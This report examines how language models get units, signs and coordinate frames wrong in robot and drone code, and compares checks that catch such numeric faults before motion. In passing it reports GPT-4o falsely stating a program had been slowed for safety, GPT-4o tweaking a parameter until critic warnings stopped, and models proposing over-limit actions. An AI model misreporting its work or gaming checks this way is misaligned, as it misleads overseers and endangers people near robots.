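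The angle unit can change within one product. The *Conventions Reference* in a 2021 version of the Omniverse Isaac Sim documentation lists radians for the simulator's core programming interface and its physics engine, but degrees for USD, the format that describes the scene. A model that writes code for both the core interface and USD has to use a different unit for each.

### Different guesses about the same library

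No published study appears to have counted unit errors in robot or drone code written by a language model. The closest measurement comes from chip design. In *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications*, Wen and Zhang (2025) asked five models from 2024 to write Python programs that draw chip layouts. Each model attempted each of 25 tasks five times. The drawing library, gdspy, uses micrometres by default, but the researchers deliberately gave the dimensions of many of the simple shapes in millimetres.

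All five models struggled with the conversion to some degree. Sometimes they ignored the requested unit. In other cases they noticed it but assumed the wrong default for the library, and the wrong assumption differed between model families. The table shows what each assumption does to a length of 10 millimetres, calculated from the units:

| Assumed default | Model that tended to assume it | Number in the code | Length drawn |
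|---|---|---|---|
| Micrometre (correct) | – | 10,000 | 10 mm |
| Millimetre | Llama 3.1 | 10 | 0.01 mm |
| Nanometre | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes | 10,000,000 | 10 m |
| Metre | GPT-4o, occasionally | 0.01 | 0.00001 mm |

A circle drawn a thousand times too small still has the right shape, so the error shows only in its scale. Llama's output sometimes stated the correct default unit but treated the user's request for millimetres as a mistake. The code then drew the shape without scaling, with a comment explaining the choice.

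The same error can occur in robot code, since some arm controllers use millimetres and others metres. It is easier to notice when code passes 100, meaning millimetres, to a function that takes metres, because the planner rejects a target 100 metres away. If code passes 0.1, meaning metres, to a function that takes millimetres, the arm moves a tenth of a millimetre and no error message appears.

A coding agent that gets an error message may still look for the cause in the wrong place. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write and debug programs that plan spacecraft routes for an asteroid-mining competition. They read more than 600 debugging iterations and identified inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and pervasive source of error. The agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, often because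 the problem statement used one unit and a library used another.

In one typical failure, an agent's program passed a distance in astronomical units to a solver that takes kilometres. The input was therefore too small by a factor of about 150 million, and the solver found no route. The agent concluded that the launch window was too narrow and kept widening it. Printing a few values might have exposed the mistake, but the agent rarely printed any.

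del Campo and colleagues also put a warning about consistent units into the agent's prompt. No attempt produced a route file that passed the competition's validator, although units were only one of several causes. They give no count for each kind of error, and neither spacecraft routes nor chip layouts are robotics. Newer models probably convert units more reliably. Even so, they can't convert correctly if the unit of a robot's function is neither documented nor something they learned in training.

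### A joint scale that was almost right

An error by a factor of 1,000 usually shows up once someone looks at the result, but a much smaller one can escape notice. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes such a case, in which people rather than a language model made the mistake. It comes from the LeHome Challenge, a competition in which two robot arms fold clothes.

The arms' software library, LeRobot, originally reported each joint's position on a normalised scale from −100 to 100, where the two ends are the limits of the joint's movement. A later release switched the default to degrees. Most of the joints move through about 200 degrees, so the two scales give nearly the same numbers.

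If a joint can move through R degrees, centred on zero, a normalised value n corresponds to an angle of

angle = n × R / 200

With R = 200, the number doesn't change. With R = 220, a normalised 50 is 55 degrees, and a program that treats it as 50 degrees is off by 5. At a distance of 30 centimetres from the joint, that moves the gripper by 2.6 centimetres. At n = 0 there is no error at all, so a test in the middle position would find nothing. (The range of 220 degrees and the distance are invented, but the resulting skew of 10% is about what Larchenko reports.)

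The mismatch affected most of the real-robot data and training. Larchenko found it two days before the deadline and corrected the recorded values with a program. The robot still came second in the final, with 865 points against the winner's 895. Larchenko thinks the disruption almost certainly reduced its performance. The released code uses degrees throughout, with no conversion between recording the data and running the robot.

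A language model could easily make the same mistake if it learned from code for the older release. Both versions accept the same numbers, and a line that sets a joint to 50 doesn't show which scale it uses.

Normalised values also occur in reward functions. In Language to Rewards, the target for a drawer is a fraction, with 0 for closed and 1 for open. If a model treated this fraction as a distance in metres, it would write 0.15 to open a drawer by 15 centimetres. For a drawer that opens by 30 centimetres, that target would mean only 4.5 centimetres.

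### Which way is positive

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used framework for robot software. Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* specifies metres and radians for ROS. For a robot's body, the x axis points forward, the y axis left and the z axis up.

The first velocity examples in *Code as Policies* use different directions. The prompt shows this code for moving backwards:

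```python
robot.set_velocity(x=0.1, y=0, z=0)
```

Codex then wrote `y=0.1` for moving right and `y=-0.2` for moving left. On a robot that follows the ROS convention, each of these commands causes movement in the opposite direction. A robot that should back away from an orange would drive towards it at the same speed.

The code is correct if the robot's x axis points backwards and its y axis points right. These axes form a valid coordinate system, the ROS one rotated 180 degrees about the vertical axis. Codex's choice for y is therefore consistent with the single example it had for x, but Codex may simply have associated "right" with a positive number.

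Liang and colleagues give two programs for "a bit to the right" that use different axes. One adds 0.1 to the y coordinate of a drinks can, and the other adds 0.1 to the x coordinate of a block. Both can be correct for their own robot. Swapping the two lines would move each object the intended distance, but at a right angle to the intended direction.

Conventions multiply once cameras and drones are involved:

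| Convention | +x | +y | +z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS, robot body | Forward | Left | Up |
| ROS, camera image | Right | Down | Forward |
| ROS, map | East | North | Up |
| North-east-down, common for drones | North | East | Down |
| Bebop drone, velocity | East | South | Down |
| Bebop drone, attitude | Forward | Right | Down |

The last two rows come from bebop_autonomy's *Coordinate System Conventions*, the documentation of one drone driver. The driver also uses the ROS body convention for standard messages. A positive turn is anticlockwise in those messages but clockwise in the drone's own attitude data.

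If a wrong sign in a displacement moves a cup 10 centimetres left instead of right, the cup ends up 20 centimetres from its target, twice as far as it started. This mistake is easy to see and correct. A wrong sign inside a feedback loop is worse, because the controller then increases the error it is meant to remove.

The prompt that Yu and colleagues wrote for their *Code as Policies* baseline uses opposite sign conventions for heading and turning speed. Headings increase anticlockwise, from 0 for east to 0.5π for north, but a positive turning speed turns the robot right, which is clockwise. Suppose a model uses the steering rule from the first section, which multiplies the heading error (here the target heading minus the current one) by a gain of 2.0. If the target is 0.5 radians to the left, the robot turns right at 1 radian per second. The error grows, so the robot turns faster, until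 it faces directly away from the target. It then jitters around that direction, because turning any further makes the opposite direction the shorter way round, which reverses the turn. The gain of 2.0 is reasonable, but the rule needs a minus sign to match the prompt's convention for turning speed.

Compass bearings combine a reversed direction with a different starting point. In ROS, a heading is 0 at east and increases anticlockwise, while a bearing is 0 at north and increases clockwise. In degrees,

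heading = 90 − bearing

A bearing of 0 becomes a heading of 90, so a program that skips the conversion sends the robot east instead of north. But both numbers are 45 at north-east, so an engineer who tested the program with that direction would see it work.

### Twenty metres above what?

A height also needs a reference point. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes software that lets language models control drones. Its developers found that, five times in their own code base, mixed altitude frames had turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

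They were mixing three conventions. Suppose that home is 100 metres above sea level:

- Measured from home, the correct number is 20.
- Measured from sea level, it is 120. Passing 20 would send the drone to a point 80 metres underground.
- On the downward axis of a north-east-down system that starts at home, it is −20. Passing 20 would send the drone 20 metres underground.

All of these numbers are plausible altitudes for a drone, so they would all pass a limit such as "no higher than 120 metres".

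In one of the five cases, the reference point had moved, because the autopilot sets zero altitude wherever the drone last armed its motors. If the drone last armed in a valley 30 metres below home, a relative altitude of 20 metres would be 10 metres below home. Choosing the constant more carefully would not prevent this, because the height it refers to changed after someone wrote the code.

*Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), which describes another language-controlled drone, also lists the need to convert explicitly from north-east-down coordinates to the ROS map convention. The conversion swaps the first two numbers and reverses the sign of the third. A program that does only one of these steps gets either the horizontal direction or the height wrong.

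### Matching dimensions, different scales

Engineers also make all these mistakes without language models. In *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024), Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues classified 228 questions from a developers' forum. Their examples include a component that sends a rotation speed in radians per second to one that expects degrees per second, and wrong or missing conversions between coordinate frames. They found no existing detection technique for 27 of their 50 kinds of misconfiguration, but there are tools for units and frames.

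These tools are static checks, which inspect the code without running the robot. The simplest kind tracks dimensions by giving each variable a combination of base units, such as metres for a distance or metres × seconds⁻¹ for a speed. Multiplying two variables adds the exponents of their units, and adding or subtracting them requires identical dimensions. The tool therefore accepts speed × time + distance and flags speed + distance as an error.

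| Checker | Source of its information | Separates metres from centimetres? | Checks frames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-Units | Known units of ROS data | No | No |
| Phys | Also the names of variables | No | No |
| PhysFrame | Frame labels, ROS conventions, fixed rotations in the code | No | Yes |
| SA4U | Drone message definitions and simulated flights | Yes | Yes |

*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why checking dimensions is not enough to catch unit errors, using an example from ArduPilot, a widely used drone autopilot. A function predicts the vertical gap between the drone and an obstacle by subtracting speed × time from the current gap. The current gap is in centimetres, but speed × time is in metres. Both are lengths, so a dimension check misses the error.

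Suppose the gap is 500 centimetres and closes at 1 metre per second for 3 seconds. The correct result is 500 − 300 = 200 centimetres. The function calculates 500 − 3 = 497, so the drone has no warning that the obstacle will be close.

Angles have the same problem. In the International System of Units, a radian is a ratio of two lengths and has no dimension. A degree is π/180 radians, so it has no dimension either. A checker has to track that factor to tell 10 degrees per second from 10 radians per second.

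SA4U adds the missing scale as a power of ten, so a metre has scale 0 and a centimetre −2. It gets many units from the definitions of MAVLink, the message format between a drone and its ground station. For other variables, it records their values during a simulated flight and compares them with quantities whose units are known:

1. If a variable always stays close to the drone's altitude in metres, it is probably in metres.
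2. If it stays at 100 times the altitude, it is probably in centimetres.
3. If the altitude later reaches the variable's value, the variable is probably a target in the same unit.

The program then turns every assignment and calculation into a constraint and reports an error if the constraints contradict one another.

In ArduPilot and PX4, another autopilot, SA4U found 14 previously unknown errors and five of six known ones. Phys found none of the 14, but that comparison used only errors SA4U had already reported, so it does not show how many others Phys might catch. The true detection rates are unknown because no one knows how many unit errors the two autopilots contain.

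In five randomly chosen files, 12 of SA4U's 32 reports (about 38%) were false alarms. Some arose because SA4U inferred the wrong unit for a variable, and others because it did not recognise conversion functions. Taylor and colleagues trace the one known error that SA4U missed to a multiplication that it wrongly treated as a conversion. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because code that multiplies by 100 may convert metres to centimetres or may just calculate a quantity 100 times larger.

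### Checking coordinate frames

*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to coordinate frames in ROS projects. It reads the frame labels in the code and assigns each frame the axis directions that ROS prescribes. It then follows the data through fixed rotations and checks whether the axes end up where they should.

In one real error, a program brought camera positions from a mapping library into ROS. It rotated the axes from ROS's forward-left-up to the library's right-down-forward but never rotated them back. A point 2 metres ahead is (2, 0, 0) in ROS's axes and (0, 0, 2) in the library's. In ROS, (0, 0, 2) is a point 2 metres overhead.

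A simple robot in the paper has 13 frames, and its developers define 12 conversions between neighbouring ones. ROS combines these to convert between any two frames, which gives 156 possible conversions. One such mistake in any of the 12 makes every conversion that uses it wrong.

The tool PhysFrame produced 190 reports on 180 projects, and 154 of the reports (81%) were correct. But most reports concerned missing frame labels or misleading names, so the 81% is weak evidence of how well the tool finds errors that would misdirect a robot. Only 17 reports were about incorrect conversions, and 8 of those were correct. A 90-degree rotation in the code may reflect a change of axis convention or a camera that someone mounted sideways, and the tool can't always distinguish the two.

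### Constants without a label

No published study appears to test these four checkers on code from a language model. PhysFrame and SA4U analyse C and C++, while most of the policy code and reward functions in the studies above are in Python, so someone would have to adapt the tools first.

Bare constants pose a harder problem. Consider a program that contains only this:

```python
turn(10)     # turn() takes radians per second
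```

A unit checker reports an error when two pieces of evidence conflict, such as a message field in centimetres and a variable in metres. It could detect the ArduPilot error because both lengths came from variables with known units. A bare number such as 10 has no unit to conflict with anything, so these tools have the least evidence to check when a model writes a constant straight into a function call.

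Variable names could provide the missing evidence. If the model writes `turn_rate_deg = 10` and then `turn(turn_rate_deg)`, a checker that uses names, as Phys does, could in principle report the mismatch. But a model that has confused the units may also write `turn_rate_rad = 10`. The name would then match the function's unit, and the checker would miss the mistake.

Unit libraries go further and make the unit part of the value. A programmer writes, for example, `degrees_per_second(10)`, and the library converts the value or rejects it. Taylor and colleagues note that popular open-source drone software does not use these libraries, because developers would have to label every variable. This is less of a problem for generated code, since a model can easily add the labels. The label can still be wrong, but if the user asked for 10 degrees per second and the program contains `radians_per_second(10)`,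 a reader can see the mistake, which would be impossible with a bare 10.

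## Checks for implausible parameters before the robot moves

A unit checker can't catch an implausible bare constant, because nothing in the code conflicts with it. Other checks compare the constant with something outside the code, such as a limit set by an engineer, a map of the room, a simulated movement or the user's request, but each misses some faults.

Suppose that a user tells a small wheeled robot, "Back up half a metre, turn 5 degrees to the left and go forward a bit, at 20 centimetres per second." The robot stands on an open floor with 3 metres free in every direction. A model writes this program (the comments are for the reader):

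```python
set_speed(20)            # meant as cm/s, but the function takes m/s
set_heading_gain(0.2)    # 2.0 would suit this robot
backward(-0.5)           # the function expects a positive distance
turn_left(5)             # meant as degrees, but the function takes radians
forward(0.8)             # "a bit": the user had 0.2 m in mind
```

Every line contains one fault. A speed of 20 metres per second is 72 kilometres per hour. The negative distance sends the robot forwards. A left turn of 5 radians is 286 degrees, which leaves the robot facing about 74 degrees to the right. The last distance is safe, but it is four times what the user wanted.

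### A filter for forbidden commands

*Code as Policies* (Liang et al., 2022) checks that a program contains no import statements, no names that begin with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. This protects the computer from a program that might, for example, delete files. The filter would reject even a harmless `import math`, but it doesn't check numbers, so all five lines pass and would still pass with a speed of 20,000.

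### Type and range rules

A stricter approach is to stop the model from writing Python. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes NRTrans, a system in which the model writes in a small robot language instead. Each command names one skill and its parameters, as in `forward 5;`. A compiler checks the program against the grammar and translates it into Python. If it finds an error, it returns a plain-language message to the model, which tries again.

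Numeric parameters must be positive, so that "forward" can't make the robot drive backwards. This rule would stop the −0.5, but it is unclear how the compiler enforces it. The grammar in the printed prompt allows a minus sign, and none of the nine printed error messages is about a number's sign or size. The only one about numbers is for malformed ones such as 123.23.45. If the rule applied to every command, it would also flag valid `goto` commands, because map coordinates can be negative.

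Chen and colleagues tested NRTrans on 25 tasks with models that are now old. They count a program as a success if it compiles and can run automatically, and as accurate if it does the requested task, regardless of the robot's location and pose. With GPT-4o, 24 programs succeeded and 21 were accurate. With the much smaller Gemma2-2b, 23 succeeded and 17 were accurate. So at least three GPT-4o programs and at least six Gemma2-2b programs compiled but did the wrong thing.

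The "correctness guarantees" in the title cover only the first measure. The tasks include "Go forward a little", but the paper doesn't state which distances counted as accurate. It also doesn't separate numeric faults from other faults or report how often the compiler rejected a good program.

Some of the same researchers extended the idea in a system called VeBot. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) open *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* with the faulty call `backward(-0.5)`. They write that the function expects a positive integer, but their corrected program contains `backward 0.5`, so the number presumably only has to be positive. VeBot also checks ranges, such as whether the gripper opening is between 0.0 and 0.8.

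A similar range for speed would catch the 20. An upper limit of 1 metre per second would catch every speed above 1 centimetre per second that a model wrote in centimetres per second instead of metres per second. Only a lower limit could catch the opposite mistake, such as 0.2 passed to a function that takes centimetres per second. Someone also has to choose the limits, or measure them as DrEureka did for simulator settings.

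VeBot's `turnleft` takes degrees, while the test tasks for NRTrans state angles in radians. The line `turnleft 5;` is valid in both languages, but the turn is probably about 57 times as large in the NRTrans language. Any rule that allows a full turn in radians, about 6.28, would accept the 5 in both cases.

VeBot has a second stage that compares each movement with a map from the robot's laser scanner. It rejects `forward 3` if the robot has less than 2 metres of free space ahead. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot first drives to the nearest known reachable point, extends the map and checks again. In the example, the floor is clear, so the 0.8 passes. The same value would fail if there were a wall 0.6 metres ahead, but only because the wall would be in the way.

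Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five models on 35 simulated household tasks. It succeeded on more than 88% of them with every model, while three methods without these checks stayed below 60%. On 15 real tasks, VeBot succeeded on 80% to 93%, compared with 20% to 40% for *Code as Policies*. That comparison favours VeBot because it could repair a program up to five times, while *Code as Policies* had one attempt.

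A task counted as a success if the program ran without errors or runtime failures, so a program that drove the robot 0.8 metres for "a bit" would count. Nie and colleagues don't report numeric faults separately or give a false alarm rate. If the model worked around a false alarm, the results would show only an extra round of repair.

Even a mathematical proof that every output stays within its range has limited value. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. An automatic audit proved key safety properties for all 174 controllers. But the best controller exceeded force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written one. The audit covered the controller's commands, not the forces they produced. It also did not reveal that the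 best controller stalled under unfamiliar conditions.

### Simulation in words

The next check takes the user's request as an input. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in place of a simulator. The model reads the code and describes the resulting motion, for example "The drone flies 10 meters up." A second model compares this description with the task and reports any mismatch. The code generator then revises the program.

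This check could catch the turn. If the prompt states that the function takes radians, the description should mention a turn of 286 degrees, which conflicts with the 5 degrees requested. It could catch the negative distance the same way. The speed would probably pass, because the drone functions in the prompt have no speed argument and the descriptions cover only position and direction. The 0.8 would probably pass too, because "a bit" gives the second model no number to compare it with.

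Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20 drone tasks with 6 to 19 actions each and repeated every experiment three times. The table shows how often the final program completed the whole task on one of their two simulated drones:

| Source of feedback on the code | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges the code directly | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Physics simulator, motion as numbers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
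| Physics simulator, motion in words | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Text simulation | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Asking a model to describe the motion before judging it evidently helped a lot. The text simulation did as well as the physics simulator, but the tasks were moves and turns in open air, where simple arithmetic gives the right answer. A language model would find it much harder to predict whether a cup will spill.

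The study is unusual in measuring false alarms. The system wrongly flagged 8.3% of correct programs with o3-mini and 6.7% with o4-mini. When programs contained at least one wrong action, it failed to identify and explain the problem in 10.0% of cases with o3-mini and 8.3% with o4-mini. The rates were similar when the descriptions came from a physics simulator, so most of the mistakes probably occurred when the system compared the descriptions with the task.

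False alarms matter more when most programs are good. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs are faulty. At the o3-mini rates, the check would catch 9 of them but also flag 7 or 8 of the 90 good ones, so almost half of the flagged programs would be good. Revising a good program could introduce a fault.

Wang and colleagues don't separate wrong numbers from other wrong actions. Their prompt contains a sign error. It states that positive Y is east, but its worked example describes a move of +5 along Y as "5 m west". The descriptions were still accurate for 97.5% to 100% of correct programs, so the models apparently followed the rule rather than the example.

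### Physics simulation

A physics simulator takes the program, a model of the robot and a model of the scene. It can reveal faults that depend on geometry, such as the suction gripper's wrong release offset in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*. That program passed the structural check, and a review by a language model only partly captured the problem, but the simulation exposed the failed release. The program had reused the 40 millimetres that suited a 100-millimetre box. For the 200-millimetre box, the correct offset was

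40 + (200 − 100) = 140 mm

*Automating Flexible Manufacturing* (Zhou, 2026), a master's thesis on the same system, reports that the agent needed 11 rounds to reach this value. During those rounds it tried offsets of 60 and 90 millimetres, which still left the release point inside the box. The failed release showed that something was wrong, but not how far off the offset was.

Some faults appear only after many repetitions. In another task, the robot had to build a pyramid from 14 tall boxes. The first two programs specified positions out of the robot's reach. The third placed six boxes before a wrist joint exceeded its limit of 120 degrees, because the joint's angle had increased slightly with each cycle. Simulating a single box would not have revealed this fault. The eighth program placed all 14 boxes.

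The simulator also produced false alarms. Stopping it through its programming interface left the boxes wherever the last run had dropped them, so the next program could fail even if its code was correct. Zhou attributes a significant portion of the failed checks to misplaced objects, without giving a number. These failures almost entirely disappeared once the agent could look up where everything was.

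The thesis doesn't always separate numeric faults from other faults, but it lists what the language-model review found before simulation. The review flagged 12 issues in 4 of 10 programs, and only one concerned excessive speed or blending (how much the arm rounds off its corners). None of the programs ran on a physical robot.

For the wheeled robot, a simulation would reveal the negative distance and the wrong turn only if someone had specified where the robot should end up. Otherwise, the robot would appear to drive normally across an open floor. The speed fault might not show up at all. If the simulated motors can't exceed 0.8 metres per second, the robot drives at 0.8 even when the program sets a higher speed.

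The weak gain is hard to detect on such a short drive. Suppose that the other faults are gone and the robot sets off at v = 0.2 metres per second with a heading error of θ = 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. With a gain k, it drifts sideways in T seconds by approximately

drift = v · θ · (1 − exp(−k · T)) / k

Over 0.8 metres, which takes 4 seconds, a gain of 2.0 gives a drift of 1 centimetre and a gain of 0.2 gives 5.5 centimetres. A test that allows an error of 10 centimetres would accept both gains. RoboDx found a similar result on longer routes, where a tenfold cut in the gain made the robot fail only 6 of 21 missions.

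### Critics that inspect the motion

A motion can complete its task and still be dangerous. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the simulated trajectory with five small programs called critics. They check for high speeds, collisions, excessive use of space, gaps that could pinch a hand, and "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point. Each critic returns "OK", a warning or an error. None of them checks joint angles against their limits, so other software has to do this, such as the controller that stopped the pyramid.

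The speed critic calculates how fast each part of the arm moves between two moments:

speed = distance between the two positions / time between them

If a part moves 3 centimetres in 0.02 seconds, its speed is 1.5 metres per second, and the critic issues a warning because the recommended maximum is 1 metre per second. It reports an error if the speed exceeds the robot's own limit. The critic's "joint speed" is the speed of a point, not the rate at which a joint turns. A wrist that spins at 10 radians per second moves a point 5 centimetres from its axis at 0.5 metres per second, so the critic would accept it.

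The collision critic encloses objects in boxes whose sides run parallel to the coordinate axes. This makes the calculation simple, but a thin stick lying diagonally gets a large, mostly empty box. The critic could report a collision in the empty part even though the gripper would touch nothing.

Kim and colleagues first tested whether the same rules would work as instructions in the prompt. They used GPT-4o on three tasks and scored each program from 0 to 10, with up to two points from each critic:

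| Task | Rules in the prompt | Separate critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |

When the rules were in the prompt, GPT-4o often declared a program safe when it wasn't. In one example, it wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety. Scores were higher on average with separate critics, but the system used all five allowed attempts on every task. Neither version reliably fixed the pinch points.

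In a study with 18 people, those who had the critics produced higher-scoring programs on the first task (6.8 points versus 5.6) and the second (6.7 versus 5.4). The difference on the third task was not statistically significant. These scores are somewhat circular because the same critics that helped people improve their programs also graded them. The score also doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, so a program that hardly moved the arm could score very well.

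Kim and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and did not compare the critics' judgments with robotics experts' judgments. Whether a warning is a false alarm may also depend on the workplace. One participant ignored the speed warnings because they assumed the robot would operate behind a barrier. Of the five critics, the speed critic is the most closely tied to a single number in the program. A collision, by contrast, can come from a wrong coordinate or a missing step, and the scores don't show which.

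### The program after every check

None of these studies ran the five-line program, so the table is this report's own analysis, based on what each check compares. It assumes that the range rules include a speed limit of 1 metre per second and that someone has given the physics simulation an expected end position.

| Check | Distance −0.5 | Speed 20 | Turn of 5 | Gain 0.2 | Distance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
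| Forbidden commands | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Type and range rules | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Map of free space | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Text simulation | Probably catches | Probably misses | Probably catches | Misses | Probably misses |
| Physics simulation | Catches | Misses if the motors have a cap | Catches | Misses if the tolerance is loose | Misses if the end position rests on the same guess |
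| Motion critics | Misses | Catches if the trajectory shows the full speed | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The last column differs from the others because better physics would not help. A physical check uses only the program, the robot and the scene. Suppose two users in the same room say "go forward a bit" and get the same program, but one wants 0.8 metres and the other 0.2. The check has the same inputs both times, so it must produce the same result, even though the program is right for one user and wrong for the other.

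An expected end position adds information only if the user supplies it. If the model that guessed 0.8 also writes the test, it will probably set the expected position to 0.8 metres ahead, and the test will pass.

### Showing the numbers to the user

Only the user knows what they meant by "a bit". RoboCritics lets people replay the simulated motion before the real arm moves, so they have a chance to object. But they may not easily see on a screen whether the robot has moved 20 centimetres or 80.

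A list of the values would be clearer. For the example, it could read "speed 72 km/h, back up −50 cm, turn left 286 degrees, forward 80 cm." The software should calculate these figures from the units that the robot's functions use. If it relied on the model's comments, it would show the turn as 5 degrees and hide the fault.

A user who asked for a 5-degree turn can reject a 286-degree one without knowing any robotics. The user can also change 80 centimetres to 20, supplying the number that the original request left out. But few users would know whether a gain of 0.2 is too low, so an engineer has to test it on a route where a slow correction matters.

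People may not read the list. One participant in the RoboCritics study admitted they didn't really analyse the automatic fixes and just clicked the buttons again if something failed. Another said seeing the fixes had given them the idea of changing a number to alter the arm's movement. The study did not measure whether people noticed distances they didn't want. A short list is probably more useful than a complete one, and it could start with the numbers the user never stated.

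### Reject, explain or clip

When a check fails, the software can refuse the command, return an explanation to the model, or clip the value, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted one.

Recent systems often combine the first two. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) places a validator between the language model and the robot. The validator blocks direct velocity commands above 1.0 metre per second or 1.5 radians per second, returns the reason to the model and logs the attempt. All the models received these limits in their prompts but still proposed forbidden actions, at rates that differed between models by a factor of up to 4.8. Some test commands, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", encouraged this.

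In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), the model proposes several movements at once. The software runs the highest-ranked one that the robot can physically perform, and it returns the reasons for rejection only if none qualifies. A movement can pass this check and still fail at the task. All four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim. The check allowed these attempts because the arm could reach the positions the models chose.

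A message that 20 exceeds the limit of 1.0 may lead the model to write 1.0, which passes the check but is still five times too fast. A better message would also give the unit, metres per second. In RoboCritics, GPT-4o repeatedly adjusted the argument of one speed-reducing function until the warnings stopped, without trying a different movement. Some of the automatic fixes were also too cautious. One participant described the arm as stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over.

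Clipping avoids the delay of another round, but it can hide a unit error completely. Suppose that the limit is 1 metre per second and the model writes speeds in centimetres per second by mistake:

| Speed the user wanted | Number in the program | Speed after clipping | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm/s | 5 | 100 cm/s | 20 times too fast |
| 20 cm/s | 20 | 100 cm/s | 5 times too fast |
| 50 cm/s | 50 | 100 cm/s | 2 times too fast |

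Each command runs at the robot's maximum speed, so the error is largest when the user wanted the slowest movement. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 centimetres to stop from 0.2 metres per second, but 50 centimetres from 1.0 metre per second. No error message appears, so nothing prompts the model or the user to check the number.

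Clipping can also change the direction of a movement. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a system that limits each displacement of a simulated arm to between −2 and 2. If such a limit applies to each axis separately, a command of (4, 1) becomes (2, 1), and its angle changes from 14 to 27 degrees. Scaling both numbers by the same factor would preserve the direction.

Clipping is still useful because a controller may issue a hundred commands per second, and the language models in ROSClaw, which took 1 to 3 seconds to respond, would be too slow to correct each one. If a controller briefly requests 1.03 metres per second, reducing that to 1.0 is harmless. But a small fluctuation can't explain a request for 20 metres per second. A sensible rule would be to clip slight excesses, refuse large ones and record both.

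Recent models still need an outside limit. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that researchers stopped real-robot trials of GPT-6 Astra for safety after the model repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable actions. Some incidents damaged equipment, but nobody was injured. The paper calls for independent checks and stopping mechanisms. It doesn't state how many of the actions resulted from wrong numbers, and the trials are too selective a sample to give a failure rate.

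If a check rejects a command in the middle of a program, the robot needs a safe way to stop. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, an error in the running code produces an action of zero, which holds the arm in place because its commands are displacements. On an arm that takes torque commands, zero would remove the force holding the arm up, and the arm would fall unless it had brakes or separate gravity compensation.
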